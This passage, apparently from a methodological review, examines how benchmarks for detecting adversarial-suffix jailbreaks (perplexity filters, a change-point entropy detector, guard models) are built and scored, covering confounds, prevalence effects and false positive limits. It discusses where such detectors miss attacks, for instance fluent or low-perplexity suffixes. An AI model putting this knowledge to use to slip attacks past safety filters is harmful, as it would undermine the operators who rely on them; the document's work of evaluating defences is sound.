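They ran the procedure separately for each of their six models. They first computed the perplexity of every attack and every candidate benign prompt over the tokens of the user's message. They then sorted the 612 AutoDAN, AdvPrompter and BEAST attacks into 70 bins by the base-10 logarithm of their perplexity. Finally, they sampled benign prompts, half from each source, so that each bin held the same share of benign prompts as of attacks. For example, a bin with 5% of the attacks (about 31) would receive 5% of the 1,012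 benign prompts (about 51).

Logarithms are useful because perplexities range over several orders of magnitude. If the bins had equal width on the original scale, a few extreme prompts would stretch the range and most of the others would fall into one or two bins. Perplexity depends on the model, so each model gets its own benign sample, and a difference between two models' scores may come partly from the different benign prompts.

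After matching, the perplexity of the whole prompt has an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51 on the six models. Alshaalan and Rodrigues point out that this follows from how they sampled the prompts. It doesn't show how a perplexity filter would perform on ordinary, unmatched traffic. A matched set tests whether a detector picks up something beyond overall perplexity. Measuring the benefit to an operator also requires an unmatched set.

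Windowed perplexity can still detect attacks when the benign prompts match them in overall perplexity. The schematic prompt had an overall mean surprisal of 6.1, while its highest chunk scored 8. A benign prompt with a surprisal of 6.1 at every token has the same perplexity, but its highest chunk scores only 6.1. In the matched benchmark, windowed perplexity still reaches an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.91 with the best chunk size for each model. Had Alshaalan and Rodrigues matched the highest chunk instead, windowed perplexity would have dropped to chance too. Matching on a detector's own statistic always handicaps that detector, so benchmark designers should state which quantity they matched.

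### What an AUROC of 0.5 leaves possible

An AUROC of 0.5 means that no single threshold separates the two classes completely, but their distributions can still differ. Suppose half the attacks have a perplexity of 10, the other half have 1,000, and every benign prompt has 100. An attack then outranks a benign prompt half the time, so the AUROC is 0.5. Yet flagging every prompt with a perplexity below 50 or above 500 would catch all the attacks with no false positives. A single threshold of 500 would still catch half of them with no false positives.

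The matched benchmark may contain a pattern of this kind. The sampling target excluded the 200 GCG and 200 AutoDAN-HGA attacks, but the evaluation includes them. If the matching is exact, the other 612 attacks have a combined AUROC of 0.5, so any departure from 0.5 in the pooled AUROC comes from the 400 excluded attacks. For LLaMA-2-7B, where the pooled AUROC is 0.46, those 400 must have an average AUROC of about 0.40. For the other five models, their average must be between 0.47 and 0.53. GCG prompts usually have a far higher perplexity than ordinary text. If they do here as well, the AutoDAN-HGA prompts must have a perplexity well below that of the benign prompts to bring the average down this far, and a two-sided rule could catch many attacks from both families.

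This would be easy to test. The baseline would score each prompt by the distance between its log-perplexity and the median log-perplexity of the benign prompts in the training data, so that both very high and very low values count as suspicious. Alshaalan and Rodrigues report only the one-sided score, so it remains unclear how much information about the attacks is left in overall perplexity after matching.

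### Benign prompts with higher perplexity than the attacks

Real benign traffic can have a higher perplexity than fluent attacks. To test this, Alshaalan and Rodrigues multiplied the attacks' perplexities by 1, 2 or 3 and sampled benign prompts to match the resulting values. Multiplying by 3 adds about 1.1 to the mean surprisal. This smaller study used the earlier pool of 724 attacks, 765 to 790 benign prompts per condition, and LLaMA-2-7B. The false positive rates below are at the threshold with the best F1 in each condition. Windowed perplexity uses 15-token chunks.

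| Benign perplexity target | Windowed perplexity: AUROC | Windowed perplexity: false positive rate | Change-point detector: AUROC | Change-point detector: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the attacks | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| Twice the attacks | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| Three times the attacks | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.18 |

In the last condition, windowed perplexity reached its best F1 by flagging almost everything. The same shift had a much smaller effect on the main benchmark. Averaged over six models, AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.80 for windowed perplexity and rose from 0.87 to 0.88 for the change-point detector. The contrast in the table is therefore partly due to the smaller study's prompts and its single model.

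Alshaalan and Rodrigues also retuned each threshold for every condition. They do not claim to have tested what happens when an operator sets a threshold once and the traffic then changes.

Windowed perplexity declined because raising a prompt's mean surprisal tends to raise the surprisal of its highest chunk too. The change-point detector's AUROC rose because the benign prompts sampled for high perplexity had lower scores than the ones they replaced. The attacks' scores cannot have changed, since the attacks were identical in all three conditions and a prompt's score depends only on the prompt, the model and the system prompt. Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest instead that the abrupt entropy changes in attacks stand out more clearly against benign text, which stays smooth even when its perplexity is high.

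This may be because they were shorter, like many of the high-perplexity benign prompts in Alon and Kamfonas. In a short prompt, a running sum has few tokens to grow over, whatever the text.

### Length as an unmatched cue

Alshaalan and Rodrigues do not describe matching their prompts by length. This could affect their detector in particular, because the highest value of its running sum tends to be larger in longer prompts even when there is no suffix. Take the simplest case, in which the standardised entropies $Z_t$ of a benign prompt are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With the slack $k$ at zero, the sum $W_t$ is then a random walk that cannot fall below zero. Over $T$ tokens its highest value is on average roughly

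$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{t \le T} W_t\Big] \approx 1.25\sqrt{T}$$

This gives about 6 for a prompt of 25 tokens and about 12.5 for one of 100. With $k = -0.5$, the detector adds half a point at every token, so the highest value grows in proportion to length, reaching about $T/2$ in long prompts. With $k = 0.5$, it subtracts half a point at every token, and the highest value grows only with the logarithm of $T$. The exact figures will differ for real entropies, which are not independent and need not have a mean of zero, but a lower slack still makes the score depend more on length.

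Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested all three values of $k$. The table shows the F1 of their detector, with the best windowed perplexity for each model as a reference.

| Model | $k=-0.5$ | $k=0$ | $k=0.5$ | Best windowed perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
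| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Lowering the slack $k$ from 0 to $-0.5$ raises F1 on all six models, by 0.08 on Vicuna-7B and by about 0.01 on four of the others. At $k=0.5$, the detector does worse than windowed perplexity on both Vicuna models. Alshaalan and Rodrigues keep $k=0$ for their main results because negative slack is not part of the classical method, and they present $-0.5$ only as a more sensitive variant.

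A length effect would produce this pattern if the attacks are longer than the benign prompts, but so would other causes. A fluent suffix may raise entropy only slightly, and a negative slack lets the detector accumulate such small rises. Alternatively, ordinary user text may have lower entropy than the system prompt on the Vicuna models, in which case a slack of $-0.5$ merely corrects a baseline that was too high. The effect of length is inferred, and nobody has tested it on this benchmark.

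A length-only baseline would test whether prompt length explains the gain. It scores each prompt by the number of tokens in the user's message and uses the same training and test folds as the detector. This gives the same ranking as the detector at $k=-0.5$ with the entropy information removed, because the final sum is $T/2$ when every $Z_t$ is zero. On Vicuna-7B, the detector's AUROC at $k=-0.5$ is 0.88. If the baseline came close to that, entropy would be contributing little. If it scored about 0.5, length could not explain the gain by itself.

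Length could also inflate the perfect prompt-level scores of Hu and colleagues, since adding a suffix makes a request longer. Their paper prints three attacked prompts, the same three requests without suffixes, and one ordinary sentence about language models. A rule that flags any prompt of more than 20 words, with words separated by spaces, classifies all seven correctly. Seven examples are too few to tell how the rule would do on the full set of 214 prompts, but this design should also include a length baseline.

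The four-cell design has the same weakness, because adding a suffix always makes a prompt longer. A builder can correct for this by adding an ordinary continuation as long as the suffix to each benign prompt, such as a sentence about the format or tone of the answer. The builder could instead sort prompts by both length and perplexity when sampling, but combining 70 perplexity bins with even five length bands would make 350 groups, many of them empty, so the perplexity bins would need to be coarser.

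### Language as an unmatched cue

The attacks in the matched benchmark add a suffix to English requests, whereas TyDiQA is multilingual, so a rule could score well just by detecting English. Suppose that all the attacks and OpenOrca prompts are in English, and that none of the sampled TyDiQA questions are. A rule that flags every English prompt would catch all 1,012 attacks and wrongly flag 506 benign prompts, giving an AUROC of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.80. By comparison, on LLaMA-2-7B, the best windowed perplexity has an F1 of 0.74 and the change-point detector 0.82. TyDiQA includes some English questions, so the rule's true scores would be somewhat lower.

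A prompt's language affects what both detectors measure, although neither identifies languages. A tokeniser that splits a language's words into many small pieces produces more tokens, and the later pieces of a word may be easy to predict from the earlier ones. Alshaalan and Rodrigues excluded Swahili and Finnish from the smaller study because these effects were extreme. They describe no such exclusion for the main benchmark.

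Users write in other languages, so it is better to keep those prompts, report false positive rates by language, and separately compare English attacks with English benign prompts. The test set would still need attacks in other languages, but translating existing ones may not give realistic examples. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that translating planted English instructions into German, Spanish, French and Chinese made 74% of them less successful. Running the search for attacks again in each language would avoid this loss.

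### Benign text that looks like an attack

Some harmless text is hard for a detector to classify, even when the builder matches averages carefully. Alon and Kamfonas had trouble with code and mathematics. The Gemini report adds URLs to the list and warns that one threshold and window size may not suit every topic. Its perplexity filter caught 68% to 90% of the attacks with unreadable strings at false positive rates of 1% or less, but the benign texts were emails. Such a filter handles emails in ordinary prose easily, so these rates may not hold for messages full of code or links.

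Different detectors misclassify different kinds of benign text. In the same report, the Gemini researchers tested ShieldGemma, a model trained to recognise unsafe content, using spam emails as the benign examples, and it produced many false alarms. They suspected that the spam resembled ShieldGemma's training data. A benchmark that compares different kinds of detector therefore needs several kinds of difficult benign text, or it will favour the detectors whose weaknesses it doesn't test.

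Curated instruction datasets are often too easy a test of a detector's false positive rate. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds so that each detector should flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. They then applied those thresholds to ToxicChat and WildChat, which contain prompts from real users. Windowed perplexity flagged 12% to 17% of these prompts, depending on the model and the dataset. The false positive rate on WildChat exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations of five detectors and four models. Chance explains some of this, because each threshold was based on only 200 prompts, but Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance should rarely push the rate above 9%.

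Some real users attempt attacks, so prompts collected from them may not all be benign. WildChat's benign labels come from an automatic process, so some could be wrong. Tehabsim and colleagues removed prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak and found little change in the results. This suggests that obvious attacks did not cause the extra alarms, though subtler ones could remain.

Many benchmarks draw their benign prompts mainly from public instruction and conversation datasets. *PromptShield* (2025), a benchmark for detecting planted instructions, combines Alpaca and Dolly with three other sources, including LMSYS, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) uses four such datasets but has GPT-4o-mini paraphrase every prompt one to three times. This paraphrasing may remove typing errors and odd phrasing, which would lower the prompts' perplexity and make them unrealistically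 easy for surprisal-based detectors to classify as benign.

*PIDS-Bench* also has a separate set of difficult benign prompts, and several other recent datasets aim to expose excessive flagging:

| Benign prompts | Source that uses or describes them | What makes them difficult |
|---|---|---|
| NotInject | *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) | Harmless text contains words typical of planted instructions |
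| Benign role-play | *GuardrailAgent* (2026) | Harmless tasks have the form of a role-play jailbreak |
| WildJailbreak, adversarial-benign part | *Making Your LLMs More Objective* | Harmless requests have wording or framing that resembles an attack |
| OR-Bench | *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* | Harmless requests appear malicious |

The WildJailbreak prompts resemble the cell with harmless requests and suffixes because they present harmless content in the form of an attack. They can't replace that cell because they imitate attacks only through wording and framing and contain no optimised string. A suffix detector should not flag them, but it should flag a harmless request that carries a real suffix.

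Filtering a set of difficult prompts can also make the set easier. The MTK researchers took 200 OR-Bench prompts for their benign reference set and kept only those that the protected model did not refuse. They argued that a detector based on the model's internal signals could not recognise the refused prompts as harmless when the model itself treated them as harmful. This filter is reasonable for reference data, but in a test set it would remove the prompts on which such a detector is most likely to fail.

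These four datasets test whether a detector overreacts to suspicious words or framing. Detectors based on surprisal or entropy are more likely to raise false alarms on harmless text that changes character partway through. A user may write "Explain this error message" and paste in 40 lines of program output, or ask for a translation of a passage in another language. Like a suffix attack, such a prompt is a short request in plain English followed by text with different statistics. Benchmark builders can make these prompts by adding code, logs, tables of numbers or foreign-language text, about as long as the suffixes, to ordinary questions. If they also record where the added text begins, they can check whether the false alarms start there.

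## How should decisions about whole prompts be scored?

On the balanced set of 1,012 attacks and 1,012 perplexity-matched benign prompts, the change-point detector reaches an F1 of 0.77 to 0.85, depending on the model, and windowed perplexity reaches 0.74 to 0.83. Alshaalan and Rodrigues obtained both results by five-fold cross-validation. They divided the prompts into five parts, chose the threshold with the best F1 on four, measured the F1 on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served once as the test set.

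| Model | Change-point F1 | Windowed perplexity F1 | Change-point AUROC | Windowed perplexity AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.82 ± 0.04 | 0.74 ± 0.03 | 0.88 ± 0.05 | 0.77 ± 0.05 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.80 ± 0.05 | 0.74 ± 0.05 | 0.87 ± 0.07 | 0.78 ± 0.08 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.77 ± 0.08 | 0.77 ± 0.05 | 0.82 ± 0.11 | 0.85 ± 0.06 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.80 ± 0.11 | 0.77 ± 0.05 | 0.85 ± 0.12 | 0.84 ± 0.06 |
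| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.85 ± 0.08 | 0.83 ± 0.02 | 0.91 ± 0.07 | 0.91 ± 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.85 ± 0.10 | 0.80 ± 0.06 | 0.91 ± 0.08 | 0.85 ± 0.06 |

The change-point detector has a higher F1 than windowed perplexity on five models and leads by only 0.001 on Vicuna-7B, where its AUROC is lower. The comparison slightly favours windowed perplexity, because it uses the window size that did best on the held-out folds for each model, while the change-point detector ran with its slack $k$ at zero throughout.

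Most of the gain comes from adding up small deviations, not from using entropy. On LLaMA-2-7B, Alshaalan and Rodrigues got an F1 of 0.87 when they applied the running sum to surprisal and 0.82 when they applied it to entropy. When they scored each prompt by its highest-scoring token, F1 fell to 0.73 for surprisal and 0.70 for entropy. They kept entropy because its normal level can be estimated from the system prompt. A running sum also tends to grow with prompt length, so with no length baseline, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from length.

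### The score for flagging everything

A rule that flags every prompt in a balanced set has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67. Whole-prompt perplexity also has an F1 of 0.67 on all six models. After matching, it ranks attacks and benign prompts almost at random, and when a score carries no information, the threshold with the best F1 is one low enough to flag everything.

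Flagging every prompt scores an F1 of 0.67 on this benchmark, so the useful part of the scale runs from 0.67 to 1. On LLaMA-2-7B, windowed perplexity scores 0.07 above this baseline and the change-point detector scores 0.15 above it. With 20-token chunks, windowed perplexity scores 0.68, barely above the baseline.

The trivial score depends on prevalence, the share of attacks in the test set. If the prevalence is $\pi$, flagging everything gives

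$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a jailbreak classifier trained on four data sources and tested on five others, and lists this split as 97% attacks. If the test portion is also 97% attacks, a rule that flags every prompt would have an F1 of 0.98.

Some papers report macro-F1, which is the mean of the F1 for attacks and the F1 for benign prompts. A detector that flags every prompt identifies no benign ones, so its F1 for benign prompts is 0. On a balanced set, its F1 for attacks is 0.67 and its macro-F1 is 0.33. A macro-F1 of 0.75 is therefore much further above what this detector scores than an F1 of 0.75 for attacks.

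### How prevalence changes precision and F1

Write $r$ for a detector's recall and $f$ for its false positive rate. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f + \pi}$$

Recall and the false positive rate depend on the detector, its threshold and the kinds of prompt it receives. Adding more benign prompts of the same kind leaves both unchanged but lowers precision and F1, because the detector raises more false alarms while catching the same number of attacks.

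The table applies these formulas to the rates of two detectors. The change-point detector had 84% recall and an 18% false positive rate in the smaller study, whose benign prompts had three times the perplexity of the attacks. The first version of LLaMA Guard had 85% recall and a false positive rate of roughly 1.1% on the separate stream of 17,297 prompts.

| Share of attacks | Change-point: precision | Change-point: F1 | LLaMA Guard: precision | LLaMA Guard: F1 | Flag everything: F1 |
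|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 4.2% | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| 0.1% | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.002 |

On a balanced set, the two detectors look fairly close, at 0.83 and 0.91. When only 4.2% of prompts are attacks, about five in six of the change-point detector's alarms are false, compared with fewer than one in four of LLaMA Guard's. A balanced benchmark doesn't show this difference, so it should report recall and the false positive rate separately, which lets readers calculate the precision for their own traffic.

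### Leaving out one attack family

An operator will meet attacks that did not exist when the threshold was set. To simulate this, Alshaalan and Rodrigues held out one attack family at a time. They tuned the threshold on the other families plus benign prompts, then tested it on the held-out family plus benign prompts. They repeated the test with pools of three, four and five families and averaged the results over all families and models.

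| Families in the pool | Change-point F1, $k=-0.5$ | Change-point F1, $k=0$ | Windowed perplexity F1 | Change-point AUROC, $k=-0.5$ | Windowed perplexity AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Four | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Five | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

At the standard setting, $k=0$, the change-point detector loses its advantage, and windowed perplexity is ahead by 0.01 to 0.02. Part of that lead comes from choosing the window size for windowed perplexity after the fact, using the best one for each held-out family.

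A change in prevalence alone could produce most of the drop from about 0.8 to about 0.5, even though the drop looks like a failure on unfamiliar attacks. In the smaller study, the change-point detector had 84% recall and a 29% false positive rate when the benign prompts matched the attacks in perplexity. On a balanced set, these rates give an F1 of 0.79. On 200 GCG attacks and all 1,012 benign prompts, the same rates would give 168 detected attacks and 293 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.51.

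Results from the main benchmark give a closer estimate of how much of the fall in F1 is due to prevalence. On LLaMA-2-7B, about 80% of the prompts that the detector flags are attacks. With an F1 of 0.82, this implies a recall of about 85% and a false positive rate of about 22%. If both rates held for every family when it was left out, the mean F1 over the five families would be about 0.56. The reported mean over all six models is 0.47. Prevalence therefore explains roughly 0.25 of the total fall of 0.34. The remaining 0.09 may come from thresholds that transfer badly, families that are harder than average, and differences between models. Flagging every prompt would give a mean F1 of 0.28 in this test, well below the reported 0.47.

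The AUROC of about 0.9 is weak evidence of generalisation. Neither detector has trained weights, so a prompt's score is the same whichever families are in the tuning data. Leaving out a family changes only the threshold, which doesn't affect AUROC. The figure is the average of the AUROCs for each family.

A builder can avoid the prevalence problem by keeping the ratio of attacks to benign prompts constant. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) does this when it leaves out one type of jailbreak at a time, sampling benign prompts to match the original dataset's ratio. It finds that a trained classifier's performance drops most on appeals to ethics, the type least like the others. For a detector with only a threshold, it is simpler to report the recall on each left-out type next to the false positive rate at the same threshold.

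### A filter in front of a guard model

The 17,297-prompt stream is closer to real traffic than the balanced set because only 4.2% of its prompts are attacks. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used it to test a system that combines the change-point detector with LLaMA Guard. The change-point detector scores every prompt, since it reuses probabilities that the protected model computes anyway. LLaMA Guard needs about half a second per prompt on a current data-centre chip, so it runs only on prompts whose score exceeds a threshold. The system treats all other prompts as benign.

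| Guard model | First filter | Precision | Recall | F1 | Guard calls saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 1 | None | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0% |
| LLaMA Guard 1 | Change-point detector | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 42.2% |
| LLaMA Guard 1 | Windowed perplexity | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 18.2% |
| LLaMA Guard 2 | None | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0% |
| LLaMA Guard 2 | Change-point detector | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 33.8% |
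| LLaMA Guard 2 | Windowed perplexity | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 13.5% |

The 42.2% saving is 7,301 calls, or about 67 minutes out of 2.6 hours at the measured speed. The combined system catches roughly 20 fewer attacks than LLaMA Guard 1 alone but raises roughly 45 fewer false alarms. Together, these changes raise F1 by 0.01. An operator who is more concerned about missed attacks than false alarms may still prefer LLaMA Guard 1 alone.

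When used as a first filter, the change-point detector can have a false positive rate that would be intolerable in an alarm. At the threshold with the 42.2% saving, it still sends 9,996 prompts to the guard, including at least 56% of all benign prompts. For a filter, the benchmark should report both the share of attacks sent to the guard and the share of traffic kept from it, because F1 ignores the benign prompts that a filter correctly holds back.

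The savings also depend on how the threshold is chosen. Alshaalan and Rodrigues reported the threshold with the largest saving among those tied for the best F1 after rounding to two decimals. The threshold with the highest unrounded F1 saves only 22.3% of calls for LLaMA Guard 1 and 16.7% for LLaMA Guard 2. They chose both thresholds on the same stream they used to measure the savings, so an operator who set the threshold in advance might save less. Choosing the threshold on one half of the stream and measuring the savings on the other half would test this.

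Without a guard behind it, the change-point detector would have a precision of only about 17% on this stream. At 84% recall and an 18% false positive rate, it would catch 608 attacks and flag 2,983 benign prompts. Those rates come from a threshold suited to a nearly balanced set, and a higher threshold would improve precision here but lower recall. To match LLaMA Guard 1's precision of 77% while catching 84% of the attacks, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 1.1%.

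Even a benchmark in which 4.2% of prompts are attacks may contain far too many. Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose this share to resemble the rate of toxic and unsafe inputs in logs of real conversations, which they put at 3% to 10%. Most such inputs, such as insults or plain requests for something forbidden, need no suffix. Searching for a suffix takes computing time and some skill, and *PromptShield* excludes optimised attacks from its benchmark because they are expensive. But anyone can copy a suffix once it is published, so the rate might jump for a few days and then fall back. A benchmark should therefore report precision at several assumed attack rates, such as 1% and 0.1%.

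### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

An operator usually sets a limit on false alarms, then asks how many attacks the detector catches within that limit. AUROC does not measure this, because it averages over all false positive rates, including ones no service would accept. Tehabsim and colleagues report that the detector MTK has an AUROC of 0.942 on SAA attacks against Llama-2 but catches only 11.4% of those attacks at a threshold meant to flag 5% of real users' prompts. If the scores of attacks and benign prompts followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.942 would correspond to a recall of about 72% at that threshold.

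The SAA scores are instead bunched just below the threshold, so recall jumps from 11.4% to 100% when the measured false positive rate rises from 5.4% to 7.6%. Reporting only one of these points would make the detector look either useless or perfect, so the full curve for false positive rates from about 0.1% to 10% is worth printing.

Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors that rely on a model's internal signals. At a limit of 1%, none of them catches more than 42% of attacks on average over twelve families, although their mean AUROCs reach 0.96. Windowed perplexity, by contrast, has a mean AUROC of only 0.57 on Llama-2 but catches every SAA attack at the 1% limit, because the SAA suffixes are so improbable. This is the relevant result for a detector of gibberish suffixes, and an average over the twelve families would hide it, because most of them have no optimised suffix.

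*PromptShield* uses a stricter false-positive limit of 0.1%, on the grounds that benign prompts far outnumber attacks. At that limit, its own detector of planted instructions catches 65.3% of attacks, while PromptGuard, an earlier detector, catches 9.4%. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, the better detector would have a precision of about 40%, so most of its alarms would still be false.

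Alshaalan and Rodrigues do not report recall at a false positive rate of 1% or 5%. The lowest rate they examine is about 10%, and they use it to study where alarms fall in the prompt. If the change-point detector's scores for benign and adversarial prompts were normally distributed with equal variance, its AUROC of 0.88 on LLaMA-2-7B would correspond to a recall of about 51% at a 5% false positive rate and 25% at 1%. The SAA case shows that such estimates can be far off, so someone needs to measure recall at these rates.

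The ranking of detectors can change with the limit on false positives. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained detectors of injected instructions and jailbreaks on one collection of prompts and tested them on three others. On a mix of harmful requests and ordinary instructions, DeBERTa, a fine-tuned language model, had the best macro-F1, at 0.753, and caught 34% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. A similar model combined with hand-written rules had a macro-F1 of 0.750 but caught 46% at the same rate. LLM Guard, a commercial-style scanner, caught no attacks at a 1% false positive rate when the benign prompts imitated the wording of attacks. On a more conventional set, it beat the detectors they compared it with at that rate.

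### Fixing the threshold before the test

A threshold chosen on the test prompts is fitted partly to chance features of those prompts, which inflates the score. Akinrele and Gowda avoid this for their macro-F1 results by choosing each threshold on validation prompts and then freezing it for all the test sets. But they read recall at 1% from each test set's own curve, which amounts to choosing a new threshold for each set so that exactly 1% of its benign prompts are flagged. An operator cannot do this because they have no labels for future traffic. Akinrele and Gowda could not have frozen a 1% threshold in advance either, because their validation set has only 41 benign prompts, and a single false alarm among those is already 2.4%.

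An operator could, like Tehabsim and colleagues, set each threshold on one set of benign prompts and measure the false positive rate on another. Recall means little without a false positive rate measured on the kind of traffic the detector will see. With thresholds set on Dolly's curated instructions, windowed perplexity on Llama-2 caught 34% of attacks on average but also flagged 16% of real users' prompts. With thresholds set on real users' prompts, the false positive rate was 6% and recall fell to 25%. For MTK, the same change lowered recall from 97% to 57%.

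The separate benign set also has to be large. Suppose an operator wants a 1% false positive rate and sets the threshold at the second-highest score among 200 benign prompts. Even if future traffic resembles those prompts exactly, the true rate can be anywhere from about 0.1% to 2.8% (a 95% range). With 1,000 prompts and the tenth-highest score, the range narrows to 0.5% to 1.7%. Tehabsim and colleagues observed a similar range with about 1,000 prompts, where their thresholds for 1% flagged between 0.4% and 2.0% of the test prompts.

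### How many benign prompts are enough

Small test sets cannot show that a false positive rate is low, even when there are no false alarms. Hu and colleagues report perfect prompt-level scores, which means that none of their 107 benign prompts triggered the detector. If the true false positive rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no false alarm among $n$ independent prompts is $(1-f)^n$. The largest rate that remains plausible at the 95% level is the one for which this chance is 5%:

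$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a detector raises no false alarms on $n$ benign prompts, the 95% upper bound on its false alarm rate is about $3/n$, an approximation known as the rule of three. For 107 prompts, the bound is 2.8%. A detector with that rate would flag 28,000 of every million benign prompts and could still have passed the test without an error. To show that a rate is at most 0.1%, a benchmark needs about 3,000 benign prompts if there are no false alarms, or about 4,700 if there is one.

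Measuring a rate takes more prompts than showing that it is below some limit. To estimate a false positive rate of 0.1% with a margin of error of 0.05 percentage points, a builder needs about 15,000 benign prompts. The matched benchmark has 1,012 benign prompts, so a measured rate of 1% would mean about ten false positives, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%.

*SoK* comes with a public collection of 1,094,122 benign prompts from 14 sources, so enough benign text is available. Attacks are harder to produce, but a benchmark can use many more benign prompts than attacks as long as it reports recall and the false positive rate separately. Running 15,000 benign prompts through a 7-billion-parameter model once takes much less computation than optimising a thousand suffixes.

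These formulas assume independent prompts, but the variation between folds in the matched benchmark suggests that its prompts are not independent. Each fold holds about 200 attacks and 200 benign prompts. If the prompts were independent, an AUROC near 0.88 should vary by about 0.02 from fold to fold. The change-point detector's AUROC varies by 0.05 to 0.12, while that of whole-prompt perplexity varies by 0.01 to 0.02, about as expected. The folds seem to be similar in perplexity but to differ in something else that affects the change-point detector, perhaps language, length or the repetition of base requests. Alshaalan and Rodrigues balanced the folds by attack family but do not mention balancing or grouping them by anything else. With this much variation, an F1 lead of 0.03, as on Vicuna-13B, is too small to establish that one detector is better.

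### Folds grouped by base request

The SAA attacks show that the number of prompts can greatly overstate the evidence. The original set has 500 prompts, but Tehabsim and colleagues found that they all share one underlying request and differ mainly in the suffix. MTK's recall on them is 0.2% on Llama-3 and 100% on Mistral, and on Mistral it ranges from 0% to 100% when only MTK's reference prompts change. Treating the prompts as 500 independent attacks would give a margin of error under 5 percentage points, but that margin would be meaningless because MTK tends to detect either nearly all of them or nearly none. The version with 850 distinct requests was needed to show that the low recall on Llama-2 and Llama-3 was not peculiar to that one request.

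A standard formula for clustered samples gives the effective number of prompts. If each request appears $m$ times and the outcomes within a request have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ prompts carry as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For the SAA set, $m$ is 500 and $\rho$ is close to 1, so the effective number is close to one. For 1,012 attacks with each request used twice and a correlation of 0.5, it is about 675.

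Grouping the folds keeps such repetition from leaking into the test. The builder labels every prompt by its base request and puts all prompts with the same label in the same fold, so a harmful request without a suffix stays with its suffixed versions. Prompts that share a template or a suffix, or that are near-duplicates, also need to be kept in the same fold. Margins of error should come from resampling whole groups, because resampling single prompts would treat related prompts as independent evidence.

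### Testing on datasets that the detector has not seen

Grouping by request does not help if all the attacks come from one source and all the benign prompts from another. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured the effect with classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets of jailbreaks, planted instructions, harmful requests and ordinary text. A classifier using Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary five-fold cross-validation, but 0.912 when Fomin left out one whole dataset at a time and pooled the results. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

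The likely reason is that a classifier can learn to recognise the dataset. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only benign text, so anything that identifies the source also reveals the label. Fomin trained another classifier to identify a prompt's source, and it was right 96.6% of the time. He does not claim that such shortcuts cause the whole gap, since removing the ones he identified hardly changed the result.

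False positive rates varied just as much between unseen sources. With a fixed threshold, the classifier flagged 0.4% of the Dolly instructions and 17.4% of a collection of company emails when each was left out of training, so a single pooled rate would be inaccurate for both.

The matched benchmark also draws its attacks and benign prompts from different sources. This matters less for the change-point detector than for a trained classifier, because the detector has only a threshold to tune. But the threshold can still fit one kind of benign text and not another. To check this, one could set the threshold on the OpenOrca prompts and measure the false positive rate on the TyDiQA prompts, then swap the two. Alshaalan and Rodrigues held out attack families but not benign sources.

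A dataset that is new to one detector may have been used to train another. PromptGuard's developers tested it on jailbreaks from datasets outside its training data, at false positive rates low enough for production. *LlamaFirewall* (2025), which describes that test, gives no results for competing detectors because the test set was chosen to be new to PromptGuard specifically. Anyone comparing trained detectors therefore has to check the benchmark's sources against each detector's training data, or train all the detectors on the same prompts.

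## How should flagged tokens be scored?

Hu and colleagues and Forough and colleagues both report an F1 and an IoU for their masks. If an evaluator pools the tokens of all prompts and counts them together, the second number adds nothing to the first, because the identity that links F1 and IoU for a single mask also holds for the pool. Splitting the denominator of F1 shows why:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{TP + (TP+FP+FN)} = \frac{2\,\text{IoU}}{1+\text{IoU}} \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{F_1}{2-F_1}$$

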